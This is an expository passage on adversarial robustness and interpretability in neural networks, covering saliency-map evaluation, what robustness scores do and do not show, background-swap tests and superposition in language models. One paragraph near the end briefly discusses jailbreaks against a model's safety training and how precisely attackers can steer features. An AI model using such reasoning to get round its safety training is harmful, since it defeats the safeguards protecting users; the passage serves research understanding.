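Moshe and colleagues judged the maps by these automatic measures alone, without human raters. They found that adversarially trained networks had better maps than standard ones. Networks they trained to ignore random noise had even better maps, although they were less robust than the adversarially trained ones. With the VGG-19 architecture, accuracy under attack was 13% for the noise-trained network and 42% for the adversarially trained one.

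Two checks would catch the mistake. The user could outline the cow and add up the map inside and outside it, which gives 1 for the cow and 3 for the ground. This works only if the map is accurate. A more direct check is to cut out the cow and paste it onto sand. If the answer changes to "camel", the network depends on the ground, whatever the map looks like. The user should also paste the cow onto a different patch of grass, since the pasting itself might have changed the answer. In this example the answer would stay "cow" on the new grass, which rules that out.

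### What a robustness score can support

Suppose a network has a robust accuracy of 60% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. If the attack was strong, the network's answers on that 60% of test images don't depend on a pattern that a change within that budget could reverse. This rules out one way an explanation of those answers could omit something important.

The score rules out nothing for the other 40% of pictures, so someone who wants to understand a single decision should attack that particular picture instead of relying on the average. The score also applies only to the kind of alteration the test allowed.

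A robustness score also gives some guidance on which tools to use. Synthetic images of units are likely to be more helpful for a robust network than for a standard one, and the names people give to units are more likely to stay accurate under attack. These expectations come from comparing robust networks with standard ones, so they don't justify ranking two robust networks by their scores. Among the 17 robust networks that Reznik and colleagues compared, robust accuracy did not correlate significantly with agreement with people.

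A score near zero is a reason for caution, because it means invisible changes can control the network's answers. But as the classifier that computes x₁ + 5x₂ showed, such a score doesn't prove that those invisible patterns affect the network's answers on ordinary photographs.

A developer cannot tell from a robustness score whether the robust features belong to the object or to its background. To claim that a network recognises animals by their bodies, the developer needs a test that changes the background. Any claim that people understand the network has to be tested on people.

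### Language models

All of this is harder to apply to language models. A small change to a pixel value leaves a picture looking the same, but text has no equally small changes, and swapping a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Text therefore has no obvious counterpart to the perturbation sets used for images.

Superposition does seem to occur in language models. Bereska and colleagues examined Pythia-70M, a very small one, and found that about 21,000 features were active at some point in one early layer. Many were rarely active, so their measure counted only about 5,600 effective features, still far more than the layer has dimensions. They didn't train the model to resist attacks, so the result doesn't show whether robustness would change the number of features or make them easier to understand.

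The link between superposition and attacks may also be weaker for text. Stevinson and colleagues point out that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, may not be able to activate the particular combinations of features that cause interference. Choosing words gives an attacker much less precise control than adjusting 150,528 pixel values separately.

Model size could also matter. Bereska and colleagues suggest that very large models might have enough room for their features. If their account of image networks also applies to these models, adversarial training would tend to add features, which would give people more to interpret.
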